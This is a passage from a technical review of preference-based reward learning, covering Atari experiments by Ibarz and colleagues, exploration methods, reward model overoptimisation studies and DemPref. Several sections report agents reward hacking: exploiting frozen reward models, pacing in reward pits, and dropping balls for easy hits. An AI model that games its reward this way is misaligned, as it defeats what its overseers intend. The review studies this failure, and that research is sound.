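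The agent still needed the imitation loss after it had learned the route, so demonstrations did more than help it get started. This suggests that the learned reward was too weak to keep the agent on the route. Pohlen and colleagues provide some support for this explanation. Their agent, a successor to DQfD, trained on the true score and kept the recorded demonstrations in every batch, and removing its imitation loss made no significant difference. They offer another reason for this result, which is that they had applied the loss to only one recording per game.

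No single setting of the loss suited all nine games, and choosing one for each game requires knowing whether the expert is good. Atari scores can be used to check this, but in tasks without a score, somebody has to judge the expert.

### How much recorded play the agent needs

Ibarz and colleagues repeated the experiment with fewer demonstrations. A fifth of them, typically a single recorded game, was enough to improve scores significantly in the games that depend on demonstrations. With half of the demonstrations, scores were similar to those with all of them.

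A fifth of the Montezuma's Revenge recordings is about four minutes of play. The benefit probably levels off this early because an expert who plays the game five times takes much the same path through the early rooms each time, and the agent rarely gets beyond those rooms. More recordings might still help if the agent got further, or in tasks that start differently each time.

Automatic labels extract more training data from the same recordings without using any human time. They raised scores in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the three games chosen for being hard to explore, and lowered them in Breakout. The other five games showed no significant difference. This is expected, since the labels help most where the oracle's answers are often ties.

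To summarise results across all nine games, Ibarz and colleagues rescaled each game's scores so that random play is 0 and the best result from any set-up is 1. The full schedule with demonstrations and automatic labels gave the best result in more than half of the games. With demonstrations, automatic labels and 3,400 comparisons, the lowest rescaled score in any game was higher than the median across games with 6,800 comparisons and no demonstrations.

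The scale doesn't show how well the agents play in absolute terms. In Seaquest, the best agent gets a 1 although its score may have been about a hundredth of the demonstrator's. The summary can therefore be used to rank the set-ups, but not to tell whether any of them solved a game.

### Do demonstrations halve the human time?

An annotator who answers 750 comparisons an hour needs 9.1 hours to complete the full schedule. The recordings of Montezuma's Revenge last 20 minutes, enough time to answer about 250 comparisons. For all nine games, the recordings total 5.6 hours, with 12 to 84 minutes per game, while completing the full schedule for every game would take 82 hours.

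This accounting somewhat favours demonstrations, because it leaves out the hours the expert spent getting good at the games. A professional game tester's time also probably costs more than that of a contractor who only has to recognise better play.

Ibarz and colleagues state that demonstrations typically halve the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. If an agent with demonstrations needs half as many comparisons, the total falls by 43%, from 9.1 hours to about 5.2 hours, which includes an average of 37 minutes of recorded play.

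The published scores for single games don't show a typical saving of this size. Six games have exact scores for comparisons alone on two schedules:

| Game | 4.5 hours of comparisons | 9.1 hours of comparisons | Comparisons, demonstrations and automatic labels | Human time for that last set-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 4,000 | 3,000 | 4,100 | 9.8 hours |
| Breakout | 40 | 100 | 85 | 9.3 hours |
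| Enduro | 1,400 | 1,600 | 1,200 | 9.8 hours |
| Pong | 19 | 19 | 19 | 9.4 hours |
| Q\*bert | 7,800 | 5,800 | 14,000 | 10.5 hours |
| Seaquest | 800 | 1,000 | 500 | 10.1 hours |

Demonstrations are clearly worth the human time only in Q\*bert. There, the shortest comparison schedule plus 84 minutes of recordings takes 2.9 hours in total and beats 9.1 hours of comparisons alone, a saving of about two thirds. In Enduro, 4.5 hours of comparisons alone produces a better agent than 9.8 hours of comparisons and demonstrations combined. In Pong, the shortest comparison schedule would have been enough, so 20 minutes of recording adds about a fifth to the human time without any benefit.

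No ratio can be calculated for Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, because agents without demonstrations never matched agents with them, however many comparisons the researchers tried. The "halves" figure is therefore an average over games where demonstrations are indispensable and games where they waste time, which makes it a poor guide to any particular game. For a new task, it is more useful to ask whether an untrained agent ever reaches the situations that matter. If it doesn't, a few minutes of demonstration will help more than any number of comparisons.

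### The headline claims

Ibarz and colleagues report in their abstract that their method beats imitation learning in seven games and is strictly superhuman in two. Both claims need some interpretation.

The paper gives three different counts of the games in which the method outperforms imitation. The results section reports that it does so in eight games, all except Private Eye, and that in six games this holds in every condition, even with the least feedback. The discussion reports that about 1,000 comparisons are enough to outperform imitation in seven. These counts can be consistent if they refer to different schedules and set-ups, but the paper doesn't specify which. With automatic labels and the full schedule, the count could be nine, since the agent scored 52,000 points in Private Eye, compared with 43,048 for Hester and colleagues' pure imitator.

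Whichever count is right, imitation is an easy baseline to beat in most of these games. The imitator trained by Hester and colleagues scored −20.4 in Pong and 196 in Seaquest, both below random play (−18 and 216). In Breakout it scored 3.5, about two points more than random play. An agent that beats such an imitator may still play badly. Training on comparisons alone is a harder baseline to beat, and adding demonstrations clearly improved on it in four games.

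Ibarz and colleagues claim superhuman performance in Pong and Enduro. They correctly point out that even perfect imitation could not have achieved it, because their demonstrator averaged −8 in Pong and 641 in Enduro. But whether the performance is superhuman depends on which human it is compared with. Although the demonstrator was an expert game tester, these were the only two of the nine games in which her best recorded game fell short of the average human score.

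The claim that the agent was superhuman in Pong and Enduro also holds under a stricter test, because its scores of 19 and 1,200 beat the human averages of 15 and 860. The agent also beat the average human in Breakout and, narrowly, in Hero and Q\*bert, which makes it superhuman in five games by this measure. Compared with the demonstrator's best game, it was superhuman in Pong, Enduro and Breakout, where it scored 85 points against 79. Breakout may have been left out of the claim because its scores varied so much between runs.

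Demonstrations helped agents make progress in games where they still scored well below the demonstrator, but contributed little to the superhuman scores. Agents trained on comparisons alone scored 19 in Pong and 1,600 in Enduro, as well as or better than agents that also had demonstrations.

### Hard-exploration games when the agent sees the score

Other researchers were working on the same hard games at the time, mostly with agents that had access to the score. Their results help separate the difficulty of exploring from the difficulty of learning without a known reward.

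Many of the scores below are not directly comparable. Atari games are nearly deterministic, so an agent can do well by memorising a sequence of moves. The standard precaution is sticky actions, where a quarter of the time the emulator repeats the previous action instead of the agent's chosen one.

| Method | Demonstrations | Sticky actions in the test | Montezuma's Revenge | Private Eye |
|---|---|---|---|---|
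| Ibarz and colleagues, score hidden | 5 human games | no | 3,000 | 52,000 |
| DQfD | 5 human games | no | 4,640 | 42,500 |
| Ape-X DQfD | 5 human games | no | 29,384 | 100,747 |
| Salimans and Chen | 1 human game | no | 74,500 | – |
| Random Network Distillation | none | yes | 8,152 | 8,666 |
| Go-Explore | its own | yes | 43,791 | 95,756 |

Ape-X DQfD, the algorithm of Pohlen and colleagues, used the same recordings as DQfD and scored six times as much in Montezuma's Revenge. It was the first deep reinforcement learning algorithm to complete the game's first level. One of its main changes is a discount factor of 0.999, instead of the 0.99 that Hester, Ibarz and their colleagues used. Rewards in this game can be several hundred steps apart, and a reward 300 steps away is discounted to 5% of its value at 0.99 but to 74% at 0.999.

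Discounting so little usually makes training unstable, so Pohlen and colleagues added a loss that penalises updates that change the value estimate of the next situation. They also compressed large action values with the function

*h*(*z*) = sign(*z*)(√(|*z*| + 1) − 1) + 0.01*z*

which turns 100 into about 10 and 10,000 into about 199. This lets the agent learn from raw scores of very different sizes. A total of 128 copies of the agent collected experience in parallel, and a quarter of every training batch came from the expert.

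The 2018 agent scored 3,000 points, about a third less than DQfD, because it learned its reward from comparisons. But DQfD scored less than a sixth of what Ape-X DQfD did with the same recordings, so most of the gap between the 2018 agent and the demonstrator was due to the learning algorithm. These experiments don't show whether a learned reward would be accurate enough for an agent that gets as far as Ape-X DQfD does.

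When Pohlen and colleagues removed the demonstrations, scores collapsed in games with sparse rewards, but in games like Seaquest the agent did at least as well without them. Ibarz and colleagues found the same pattern, so it doesn't depend on the reward being learned.

Salimans and Chen trained an agent using a demonstration, without having it imitate the demonstrator. They recorded one 15-minute game of Montezuma's Revenge, scoring 71,500 points with a tool that let them rewind and correct mistakes. The agent starts training from a saved position near the end of the recording, where it may need only one jump to reach a reward. Once at least 20% of its attempts from there match the demonstrator's score, the starting point moves slightly earlier. This repeats until the agent starts from the beginning of the game.

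A toy problem illustrates the benefit. An agent walks along a cliff, and at each step one of two actions leads forward and the other over the edge. A random agent needs about 2²⁰, or a million, attempts to complete a walk of 20 steps. If the agent instead starts from the end and works backwards, the number of steps it needs grows only with the square of the walk's length, and is on the order of 400 for this walk.

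The agent scored 74,500, more than the demonstration, because it collected extra diamonds. But the method needs an emulator that can restore any saved position. Training took two weeks on 128 graphics processors and used about 50 billion frames, 250 times the experience of the 2018 agents. With sticky actions, the score fell to about 10,000. The same method worked much worse in Gravitar and Pitfall.

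A criticism of all these Atari results is that each game starts in nearly the same way, so a few recordings can cover most of what the agent will meet. In *Making Efficient Use of Demonstrations to Solve Hard Exploration Problems*, Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2019) tested demonstrations on eight tasks they built in a 3D world, where the objects, colours and layouts change every time. In one task, the agent has to find a bat, knock a ball off a stand, pick up the ball and use it to open a door. The only reward is for an apple behind the door.

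The R2D3 agent combines Q-learning from demonstrations with a network with memory. With 100 demonstrations per task and at least 10 billion steps of practice, it learned six of the eight tasks and matched or beat the human players in four. Pure imitation, R2D3 without demonstrations, and a version of DQfD, which has no memory, all failed to learn any of the tasks.

Demonstrations steered exploration towards useful actions, and the agents learned the rest of the task through reinforcement learning. In the bat task, R2D3 agents soon learned to pick up and raise the bat, long before they had earned any reward, while agents without demonstrations hardly touched it. Gulcehre and colleagues found that R2D3 worked best with a very small share of demonstration data in each batch. This fits the result in Enduro, where too much attention to the expert held the agent back.

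Burda and colleagues used no demonstrations. Their method, Random Network Distillation, gives the agent a bonus for seeing something new. A fixed network with random weights turns each screen into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to predict those numbers from the screens the agent has visited. Its predictions are accurate for familiar screens and poor for unfamiliar ones, so its error can serve as the bonus.

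The agent averaged 8,152 points in Montezuma's Revenge, above the average human's 4,753, and often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level. It still failed where it had to plan far ahead. The last room lies behind two locked doors, so the agent has to save two of the four keys and give up the immediate reward it would get for using them elsewhere. In Private Eye it scored 8,666, far below every method that used demonstrations, and in Pitfall it scored −3.

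Burda and colleagues also trained an agent on the bonus alone, without the game score. In four out of five runs, its best game of Montezuma's Revenge scored 6,700 points. The 2018 agent averaged 3,000 with demonstrations, comparisons and automatic labels, so this result weakens the case for human feedback. However, the figures aren't equivalent, because one is a best game and the other an average, and the bonus-only agent played about ten times as much. It also did well because of the game's design. Keys open doors to new rooms, so an agent looking for novelty picks up points on the way. The method wouldn't work for a task such as cleaning a kitchen, which a robot would not complete just by looking for novelty.

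Go-Explore, the strongest of these methods on Montezuma's Revenge, has the agent produce its own demonstrations. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020) describe the most developed version in *First return, then explore*. They attribute earlier failures to agents forgetting how to get back to promising places or losing their way while returning. Go-Explore keeps an archive of places it has visited, treating screens that look alike when shrunk as the same place. It repeatedly picks a place, restores the emulator to that point, takes random actions from there and adds any new places to the archive.

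This produces high-scoring sequences of moves that would fail if anything went slightly differently. A second phase therefore trains an ordinary agent with sticky actions, using the backward method of Salimans and Chen with the best sequences in place of human recordings. These agents averaged 43,791 in Montezuma's Revenge. When the researchers also gave the exploring program the character's room, position and keys, the average rose to 1,731,645, more than the human record of 1.2 million. *Go-Explore* (2019), an earlier report on the method, gave a score of 666,474 with this kind of help.

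Restoring saved positions is possible in an emulator but not in most real tasks. Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020) did without it in *Agent57*. They trained a family of policies, from very exploratory to purely reward-seeking, and a mechanism that learns which of them to use. Agent57 was the first deep reinforcement learning agent to beat the standard human benchmark in all 57 games of the Atari suite. Ecoffet and colleagues object that Agent57's tests were easier because they were mostly deterministic.

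Agent57 was also slow to learn. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) lists its Q\*bert score as 3,807 after a billion frames and 437,607 after 90 billion. The paper's agent, MEME, scored 96,190 after 200 million frames, equal to the 50 million steps Ibarz and colleagues allowed. Their agent, which could not see the game score, reached 14,000.

By 2026, exploration in Atari had long stopped being a barrier for agents that see the score and can practise enough. Demonstrations remained useful where practice is limited and agents can't restart from a saved position, especially on real robots. In 2025, BRIDGE still combined demonstrations with comparisons for tasks without a known reward.

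## Where the learned reward went wrong

Ibarz and colleagues trained their agents on a learned reward but graded them on the game score. An agent could therefore score badly for several reasons:

- The reward model doesn't fit the annotator's answers.
- The agent fails to maximise the predicted reward.
- The annotator makes mistakes.
- The annotator wants something other than a high score.

The synthetic oracle takes its answers directly from the score, so only the first two causes can occur with it. Ibarz and colleagues used this to separate the causes. They checked how closely the reward model followed the score when the oracle supplied the answers. Then they replaced the oracle with people, and finally they made the oracle give wrong answers on purpose to see how much damage mistakes do by themselves.

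### Predicted reward against true reward

After a successful run on the full schedule, the researchers froze the agent and the reward model and let the agent play. They plotted true reward against predicted reward, with one point per sequence, summing the rewards over sequences of 25 steps (the length of a clip) and 1,000 steps (a little over a minute). If the learned reward were perfect, all the points would lie on a rising straight line. The line's height and slope don't matter, since shifting or rescaling the reward doesn't change the agent's goal.

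The short sequences are the harder test because they are sensitive to timing. If the reward model predicts the reward for picking up a key half a second too early, the predicted reward can fall in one 25-step sequence and the actual points in the next, which puts both sequences off the line. With 1,000-step sequences, the two will almost always fall in the same sequence.

With synthetic labels, the learned reward followed the true one reasonably well in most games, especially over 1,000 steps. Ibarz and colleagues conclude that the reward model was fitting its data, so when these agents scored badly, the more likely cause was the agent's failure to maximise the reward. Besides the shortage of informative comparisons in games with sparse rewards, the plots revealed two weaknesses:

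- Comparisons convey the size of a reward poorly. A clip worth 10 points loses to a clip worth 11 and to a clip worth 100, and the annotator's answer is the same both times. The reward model can only work out that 100 is much more than 11 if it also sees clips worth amounts in between.
- The reward model is less accurate over short intervals, and an agent can exploit rewards that come at slightly the wrong moment.

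The sequences in this check come from the play of the agent that trained with the reward model, so they show only whether the two rewards agree in situations that this agent visits. They don't show what the reward model would predict for an agent that behaves differently, and this limitation turned out to be important. The plots for synthetic labels use the most successful of three runs.

### People in place of the oracle

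For the runs with human annotators, Ibarz and colleagues hired contractors with no experience of reinforcement learning and told them to judge only the outcome visible in each clip. The agents had demonstrations but no automatic labels. The contractors worked on both the full schedule and the one with half as many comparisons. Each condition had one run, compared with three for the oracle.

In most games the agents scored about as well as they did with the oracle. They did better only in Beamrider, and clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong.

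Christiano and colleagues had pointed out that a person may reward progress towards a goal as well as its achievement. This is known as reward shaping, and it can make a task easier to learn. Ibarz and colleagues think it probably explains why people did better in Beamrider, and they also blame it for people's worse results in three other games.

In Pong and Breakout, the annotators cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. The instructions may have encouraged this, since a 1.7-second clip often shows a hit but may end before the resulting point. An agent that learns to value hits will sometimes drop the ball on purpose, because the game then restarts with a ball that is easy to hit, but in Pong every dropped ball gives the opponent a point. Even the shortest schedule, 1,133 comparisons, was enough to master Pong when the oracle made the comparisons. The agent did worse with human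 annotators, although its score improved significantly between the half schedule and the full one.

In Montezuma's Revenge, the annotators marked down clips in which the character died, although the game score has no penalty for dying. In a room with a rolling skull and several long drops, the easiest way to stay alive is to do very little, and the agent became passive.

The annotators also tried to help the agent explore by preferring clips in which it seemed to be heading somewhere in particular. This created what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", in which the agent repeated the same fruitless behaviour. A pit could form if clips of the character walking right won, while clips of it walking left tied with clips of it standing still. The reward model would then predict a positive reward for each step right and none for each step left, so the agent could collect more reward by pacing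 back and forth than by reaching the key.

Imprecise human judgements did much less harm than systematic preferences of this kind. In Q\*bert, where the player scores by changing the colour of tiles, the reward model trained on human answers couldn't distinguish clips with one newly coloured tile from clips with two, while the model trained on the oracle's answers could. Over 1,000 steps the difference hardly mattered, and both models' rewards tracked the score well. The pattern was similar in Hero.

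The comparison between human contractors and the oracle is hard to interpret for three reasons. With only one run per condition, differences between them could be due to chance, particularly in Breakout, where scores vary a lot between runs. The contractors' answers also arrived only every six hours, while the oracle answered after every iteration, so the human-trained reward models lagged further behind their agents. And in the plots of predicted against true reward, the models trained on the oracle's answers had automatic labels, while those trained on human answers did not. Automatic labels raised scores in Montezuma's Revenge, so they may explain some of the gap in that game.

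### How much mistakes matter

The contractors got 5% to 10% of their answers wrong. To measure the effect, Ibarz and colleagues had the synthetic oracle make mistakes at different rates, using the full schedule without automatic labels, as in the human runs. Error rates of 5% to 10% had little effect in most games but lowered scores significantly in Montezuma's Revenge. Mistakes therefore partly explain the poor results with human labels in that game. In Pong and Breakout, the annotators' different goals are the better explanation.

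A rough calculation suggests why Montezuma's Revenge is so sensitive to labeling errors. Suppose only 340 of the 6,800 pairs (5%) differ in points and the other 6,460 should be ties. If an annotator gets 5% of all pairs wrong, and picks a random winner whenever she gets a tie wrong, she produces 323 false winners and 323 correct ones. At an error rate of 10%, she produces 646 false winners and 306 correct ones. The false winners are random and partly cancel out, but a network with only a few hundred correct preferences to learn from can easily fit some of the noise. Private Eye also has many ties, but in that game comparisons without automatic labels did more harm than good even when the oracle made no mistakes.

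### Why the Seaquest agents never surfaced

In Seaquest, no agent in any set-up learned to bring the submarine up for air, which kept all their scores low. The oracle made no mistakes there, and the agents may well have been maximising their reward.

This happened because of how Ibarz and colleagues hid the game's signals. The agents never saw a game end, only a new game following the old one, so the only penalty for running out of air came from the oracle. That penalty was too small, because an agent gained more from the extra shooting time underwater than it lost when the game ended.

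Comparisons also didn't capture how much more a player earns by collecting all the divers and bringing them to the surface than by shooting enemies, which is the problem with reward sizes described above. The agents had the expert's recordings, but imitating her was not enough to make them surface.

Hiding the end of the game changed the task, and a larger penalty might have restored the original one. Someone designing rewards for a real task faces the same difficulty when deciding how bad it is for a robot to break something.

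### Training on a frozen reward model

Ibarz and colleagues also tested whether a finished reward model could train a new agent. For each game, they took the reward model from the best run on the full schedule, froze it and trained an agent on it from scratch.

Training the new agent should have been easier than the original training, since the reward was already accurate at the start and didn't change. But the new agent didn't do significantly better than the original ones in any game. Ibarz and colleagues take this as a sign that training the agent and the reward model together is not a problem in itself.

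In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents did much worse. During training, predicted reward rose sharply while the game score collapsed. The agents were reward hacking: they had found behaviour that the reward model rated highly but that earned few points. Poorly timed predicted rewards can cause this. For example, if the reward model also gives credit for the moments just before the character takes a key, an agent could approach the key and back away indefinitely, because taking the key would end the reward.

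Continuing to collect comparisons during training can correct this kind of behaviour. Once the agent spends a noticeable share of its time on a trick, random clips will include it, and the annotator can mark it as worthless. Ties help too. Suppose a clip of the trick has a predicted total reward 3 higher than an ordinary clip without points, and the oracle calls the pair a tie. The tie adds about 1.24 to the reward model's loss, compared with 0.69 if the two totals were equal, so training pushes the totals together. Christiano and colleagues also observed that ties are quite informative as long as they aren't too common. Ibarz and colleagues compare the process to adversarial training, in which a network learns from inputs designed to fool it.

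The agents that kept receiving new comparisons during training sometimes hacked the reward too. Ibarz and colleagues saw scores drop temporarily while predicted reward rose, especially when the labels contained mistakes.

### Does continued feedback prevent reward hacking?

Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only when the reward model was frozen. They concluded that keeping a person in the training loop "is effective in preventing reward hacking in Atari games". Christiano and colleagues had made a similar claim in 2017.

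The evidence that frozen reward models fail is fairly convincing, even though the published training curves show only one run per game. The researchers froze the reward model whose agent had done best, which made the test favourable to the frozen model, but it still failed badly in three of nine games.

The claim that continued feedback prevents hacking is weaker. The evidence is that the researchers saw no persistent hacking in the other runs, but they don't describe a systematic check for it. The claim also applies only when the annotator and the experimenter want the same thing. In the Pong and Breakout runs with human annotators, comparisons continued to the end, and the agents still dropped balls to get easy hits. An annotator who prefers hits will keep rewarding this behaviour however often she sees it.

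Continued feedback can also correct only what appears in the clips. By the end of the full schedule, the annotator receives about five pairs of clips per iteration, or ten of the 4,000 clips that would fit in 100,000 steps of play. Behaviour that takes up 1% of the agent's time would appear about once in ten iterations, or a million steps. In Atari, something that rare can't affect the score much, but a rare mistake by a real robot could be expensive.

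Finally, a frozen reward model can't always be avoided. Anyone who reuses a learned reward to train a better agent, or an agent for a different machine, has a model that no longer receives new comparisons.

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) argue in *On the Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* that if a learned reward can't train a new agent, the method has learned a policy rather than a reward. They trained an agent and a reward model together on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot that learns to run, then froze the reward model and trained new agents on it. They varied how long the first agent practised between rounds of comparisons but kept the number of comparisons the same.

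The longer the first agent practised, the better it ran and the worse the new agents did. Each setting had ten reward models and five new agents per model, so this result comes from many more runs than the Atari one. McKinney and colleagues found that with 8 million steps of practice, almost all the comparisons were between clips of good running, while with 1 million steps they covered good and bad running more evenly. They suspect that the longer practice leaves the reward model with too little data on bad running to guide an agent that is just starting to learn.

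The Atari agents seem to have failed differently. Their scores fell partway through training, when they found a loophole, which suggests that the reward model had guided them adequately until then.

McKinney and colleagues also tested averaging several reward models in a grid world where the agent earns reward for staying in one of two rooms. With a single reward model, some new agents did much better than the original, and almost as many did much worse, scoring close to zero. With the average of five models, every new agent did at least as well as the original. A single network can happen to predict a high reward where it has no data, but five networks rarely make the same error. The original agents did equally well either way. Ibarz and colleagues had stopped using several reward models because it didn't improve their online training, and this result suggests that the main benefit may only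 appear once the reward is frozen. However, the grid world is tiny, and nobody has shown that averaging would have prevented the failures in Hero or Montezuma's Revenge.

### Accurate on comparisons, wrong when maximised

Other work has examined why a reward model that predicts comparisons well can still be a bad goal. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) describes reward models for grid worlds and Atari games, trained directly on the true reward along an expert's play. Some depended on features that only happened to accompany the reward, and their output changed when the researchers altered the environment. The effect on the agent was hard to predict, because a distorted reward sometimes still produced a good policy.

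In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied the problem on three simulated robot tasks: touching a target with an arm (Reacher), feeding a patient with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a patient's arm. They trained each reward model on 52,326 synthetic comparisons between whole attempts, far more than any Atari agent received, then trained a policy on the predicted reward.

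| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new comparisons | Success rate, trained on learned reward | Success rate, trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The learned reward was also higher for these poor policies than for the good policies trained on the true reward. The agents had therefore succeeded in maximising a reward that was wrong.

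In the feeding task, nearly every recorded attempt brought the spoon to the patient's mouth from the front. Along this path, the distance to the mouth and the signed difference in position (positive in front of the mouth, negative behind it) both shrink, and the reward model learned to use the signed difference. The agent could therefore lower this difference further by moving the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head. In Reacher, fast rotation happened to correlate slightly with high reward, so the agent learned to fold its arm and spin. The training data contained no arms spinning that fast, so the model's high accuracy on new comparisons did not reveal the problem.

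The plots from the Atari work have the same limitation, since they also show the reward model on behaviour similar to its training data. The model could therefore look well aligned in the plots even though performance collapsed when a new agent trained on the frozen model.

Labeling errors did more harm in Tien and colleagues' experiments than in those of Ibarz and colleagues. When Tien and colleagues flipped 10% of the labels at random, the reward models remained accurate on new comparisons, but the policies became much worse. Larger data sets with errors did not reliably help and sometimes made the policy worse. The two studies may differ because Tien and colleagues collected all their comparisons before training the policy, while the Atari agents received new ones throughout training.

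Adding a penalty for straying from the situations in the training data, an obvious remedy, didn't help. The agents found ways to exploit the combined reward and penalty, and the results were even worse.

### How true reward rises and then falls

The collapse in the three Atari games is an extreme form of an effect that researchers have since measured in language models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human annotator with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, much as the Atari work used the game score. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, then optimised language models to maximise the smaller models' predictions. Because the 6-billion-parameter model defined the true reward, they could measure that reward throughout the optimisation.

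The true reward rose at first and later fell, while the predicted reward kept rising. For reinforcement learning, the curve fits the formula

*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β ln *d*)

Here *d* measures how far the trained model has moved from its starting point. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. α determines how quickly the true reward rises at first, and β how quickly the gains erode. With α = 1 and β = 0.3, for example, the true reward peaks at about 3.1 when *d* is 10.3 and returns to its starting value by *d* = 28. The formula doesn't hold very close to the starting point, where it would give an infinite slope.

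With larger reward models, true reward fell more slowly as training continued. More comparisons also gave higher true reward, although below about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were hardly better than chance. A penalty on KL divergence, like the one used for InstructGPT, had the same effect as stopping training earlier and didn't raise the peak true reward. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their settings.

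They distinguish two main causes. The first is that a reward model's errors are partly noise. An agent that picks the answers with the highest predicted reward will pick some that the model overrated by chance, so the true reward rises less than predicted, though it still rises. The second, which accounts for most of the fall, is answers unlike anything in the reward model's training data. For instance, if longer answers are usually better in that data, the reward model may keep rating them higher long after extra length has stopped helping.

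New comparisons of the latest answers should reduce the second problem but not the first. Gao and colleagues calculated the gain by assuming that α and β stay the same in each round and that the distances add up. If training covers the distance *d* in *k* rounds, each with a new reward model, the true reward is β*d* ln *k* higher than with a single round. The formula implies that the highest achievable true reward is *k* times as high, which clearly can't continue forever, and Gao and colleagues expect it to hold only up to some number of rounds.

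Gao and colleagues' experiments leave out the failure that human annotators caused in Pong and Breakout. They treat the large reward model's answers as correct by definition, so they can't show what happens when annotators' answers differ from what people really want. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their set-up.

### Tests of repeated feedback

Tien and colleagues tested whether continued comparisons would fix their robots' rewards. Starting from a reward model trained on recorded attempts, they ran 50 rounds. In each, they collected ten attempts by the latest policy, compared them with each other and with the older attempts, and trained both the reward model and the policy further. The reward model remained accurate on new comparisons, but the policy remained poor. They describe the test as preliminary, and the training in each round was short, but the result is a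 direct counterexample to the idea that fresh comparisons are always enough.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested the question more thoroughly on small language models. A reward model with 7 billion parameters served as the annotator, the policy had 410 million parameters and the learned reward models had 70 or 160 million. In each of four rounds, they collected new comparisons of answers to 1,000 prompts, trained a new reward model and ran reinforcement learning. They ran most settings eight times.

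Repeated feedback helped a lot. In the first round, the true reward fell below zero at a KL divergence of about 200 from the starting policy. In the fourth round, it stayed positive at that distance for every method of choosing the training data. But the improvements shrank after about three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained in every setup tested. The improvements fell far short of the steady growth in Gao and colleagues' formula, which makes the assumption that α and β stay constant look doubtful.

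The two choices that mattered most were the reward model's training data and the policy's starting point in each round. Training each reward model on all the comparisons collected so far worked better than using only the latest ones or a fixed-size sample. Ibarz and colleagues had done the same with their annotation buffer. The safest starting point for the policy was the model that had only imitated demonstrations. When the researchers continued from the latest policy instead, it overoptimised again in the second round and never recovered, and its true reward stayed at or below zero in the last two rounds.

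The Atari agents continue from the latest policy, so by this result they should have been at risk. But they train in 500 short rounds instead of four long ones, so they have less time to learn to exploit a loophole before new comparisons arrive. The expert's recordings and the large-margin loss also keep pulling them towards the demonstrated play. Nobody seems to have tested which of these protected the agents, but in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, scores fell when Ibarz and colleagues phased out the large-margin loss, even though the comparisons continued.

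More comparisons per round would be another way to make a reward model harder to exploit, but an expensive one. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive how much reward an agent can gain from *M* comparisons if its KL divergence from the starting model stays below *K*. The gain grows roughly in proportion to

√min(ln *M*, *K*)

Once *K* exceeds ln *M*, where *M* is the number of comparisons, moving further from the starting model brings no more true reward and risks reward hacking. Multiplying the number of comparisons by 100 raises this limit by only ln 100, or about 4.6. If the same law applied to Atari, going from the shortest schedule (1,133 comparisons) to the full one (6,800) would increase the attainable gain by about 12%. In tests with up to 300,000 comparisons from a 70-billion-parameter reward model, the formula explained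 97% to 99% of the variation in the results.

The theory behind the formula is highly simplified. It treats the quality of each possible answer as an independent random number, so comparing two answers gives no information about a similar third one. It also assumes that researchers choose which pairs to compare without any information about how good the answers are. Continued feedback breaks this assumption because the new pairs come from the latest policy, which earlier comparisons have already improved. The bound therefore applies to a reward model trained on a single batch of comparisons, like the frozen ones, and doesn't show how much further an agent can safely be trained if new comparisons are collected as it learns.

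## One probability distribution over rewards from demonstrations and comparisons

The reward model in the Atari work predicts one number for each screen, with no indication of how reliable that number is. A year after the Atari paper, Palan and colleagues at Stanford University published DemPref, a method for teaching robot arms that instead keeps a probability distribution over possible rewards. This distribution is the robot's belief about what a person wants, and both demonstrations and comparisons update it.

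They considered the Atari method impractical for physical robots because it needs thousands of comparisons, and data from people controlling robots is difficult and expensive to collect. They assumed instead that the reward has a simple form with only a few unknown numbers, and computed each question so that its answer would rule out as many candidate rewards as possible. People in their study took about 30 minutes to train an arm with seven joints to reach for a goal, which is fast enough to learn a separate reward for every user. The full Atari schedule takes about nine hours of judging.

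Demonstrations also play a different role in DemPref. In Atari they train the agent directly, through the large-margin loss, and they affect the reward model only if the researchers add automatic labels. In DemPref they affect only the probability distribution over rewards, and a separate algorithm later trains a policy to maximise the learned reward. The robot therefore doesn't copy a clumsy demonstrator's movements, but, like a T-REX agent, it gets no help with exploration from the demonstrations.

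### From demonstrations to a belief

DemPref describes a trajectory ξ, a complete recorded movement, by a short list of numbers called features, Φ(ξ). Its reward is a weighted sum of them:

*R*(ξ) = *w* · Φ(ξ) = *w*₁Φ₁(ξ) + *w*₂Φ₂(ξ) + …

In the reaching task, the features are the gripper's average distance from the goal, its average height above the table and its average distance from an obstacle. Because the researchers choose the features, DemPref has to learn only three reward weights, while the Atari reward model has at least 64,000 parameters. But DemPref can never learn a preference about something the features leave out.

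Doubling all the weights doesn't change which trajectory is best, so Palan and colleagues only consider weight vectors of length 1 or less. Before seeing any evidence, they treat all of these vectors as equally likely.

The next ingredient is a model of how people demonstrate. DemPref assumes that a person usually picks good trajectories but makes mistakes:

*P*(ξ | *w*) ∝ exp(β_D *w* · Φ(ξ))

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", and β_D is the rationality coefficient. When β_D is 0, the person moves at random, and when β_D is large, she almost always picks the best trajectory. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) shows that choosing β_D is equivalent to specifying how far, on average, the person falls short of the best possible reward. In the journal version of DemPref, Bıyık and colleagues set β_D to 0.02 for most experiments, which treats a demonstration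 as weak evidence.

Bayes' rule turns this model around to give a belief about the weights. The new belief is proportional to the old one multiplied by the probability of the evidence. For several independent demonstrations, DemPref's published formula is

belief(*w*) ∝ exp(β_D *w* · [Φ(ξ₁) + Φ(ξ₂) + …]) inside the ball, and 0 outside

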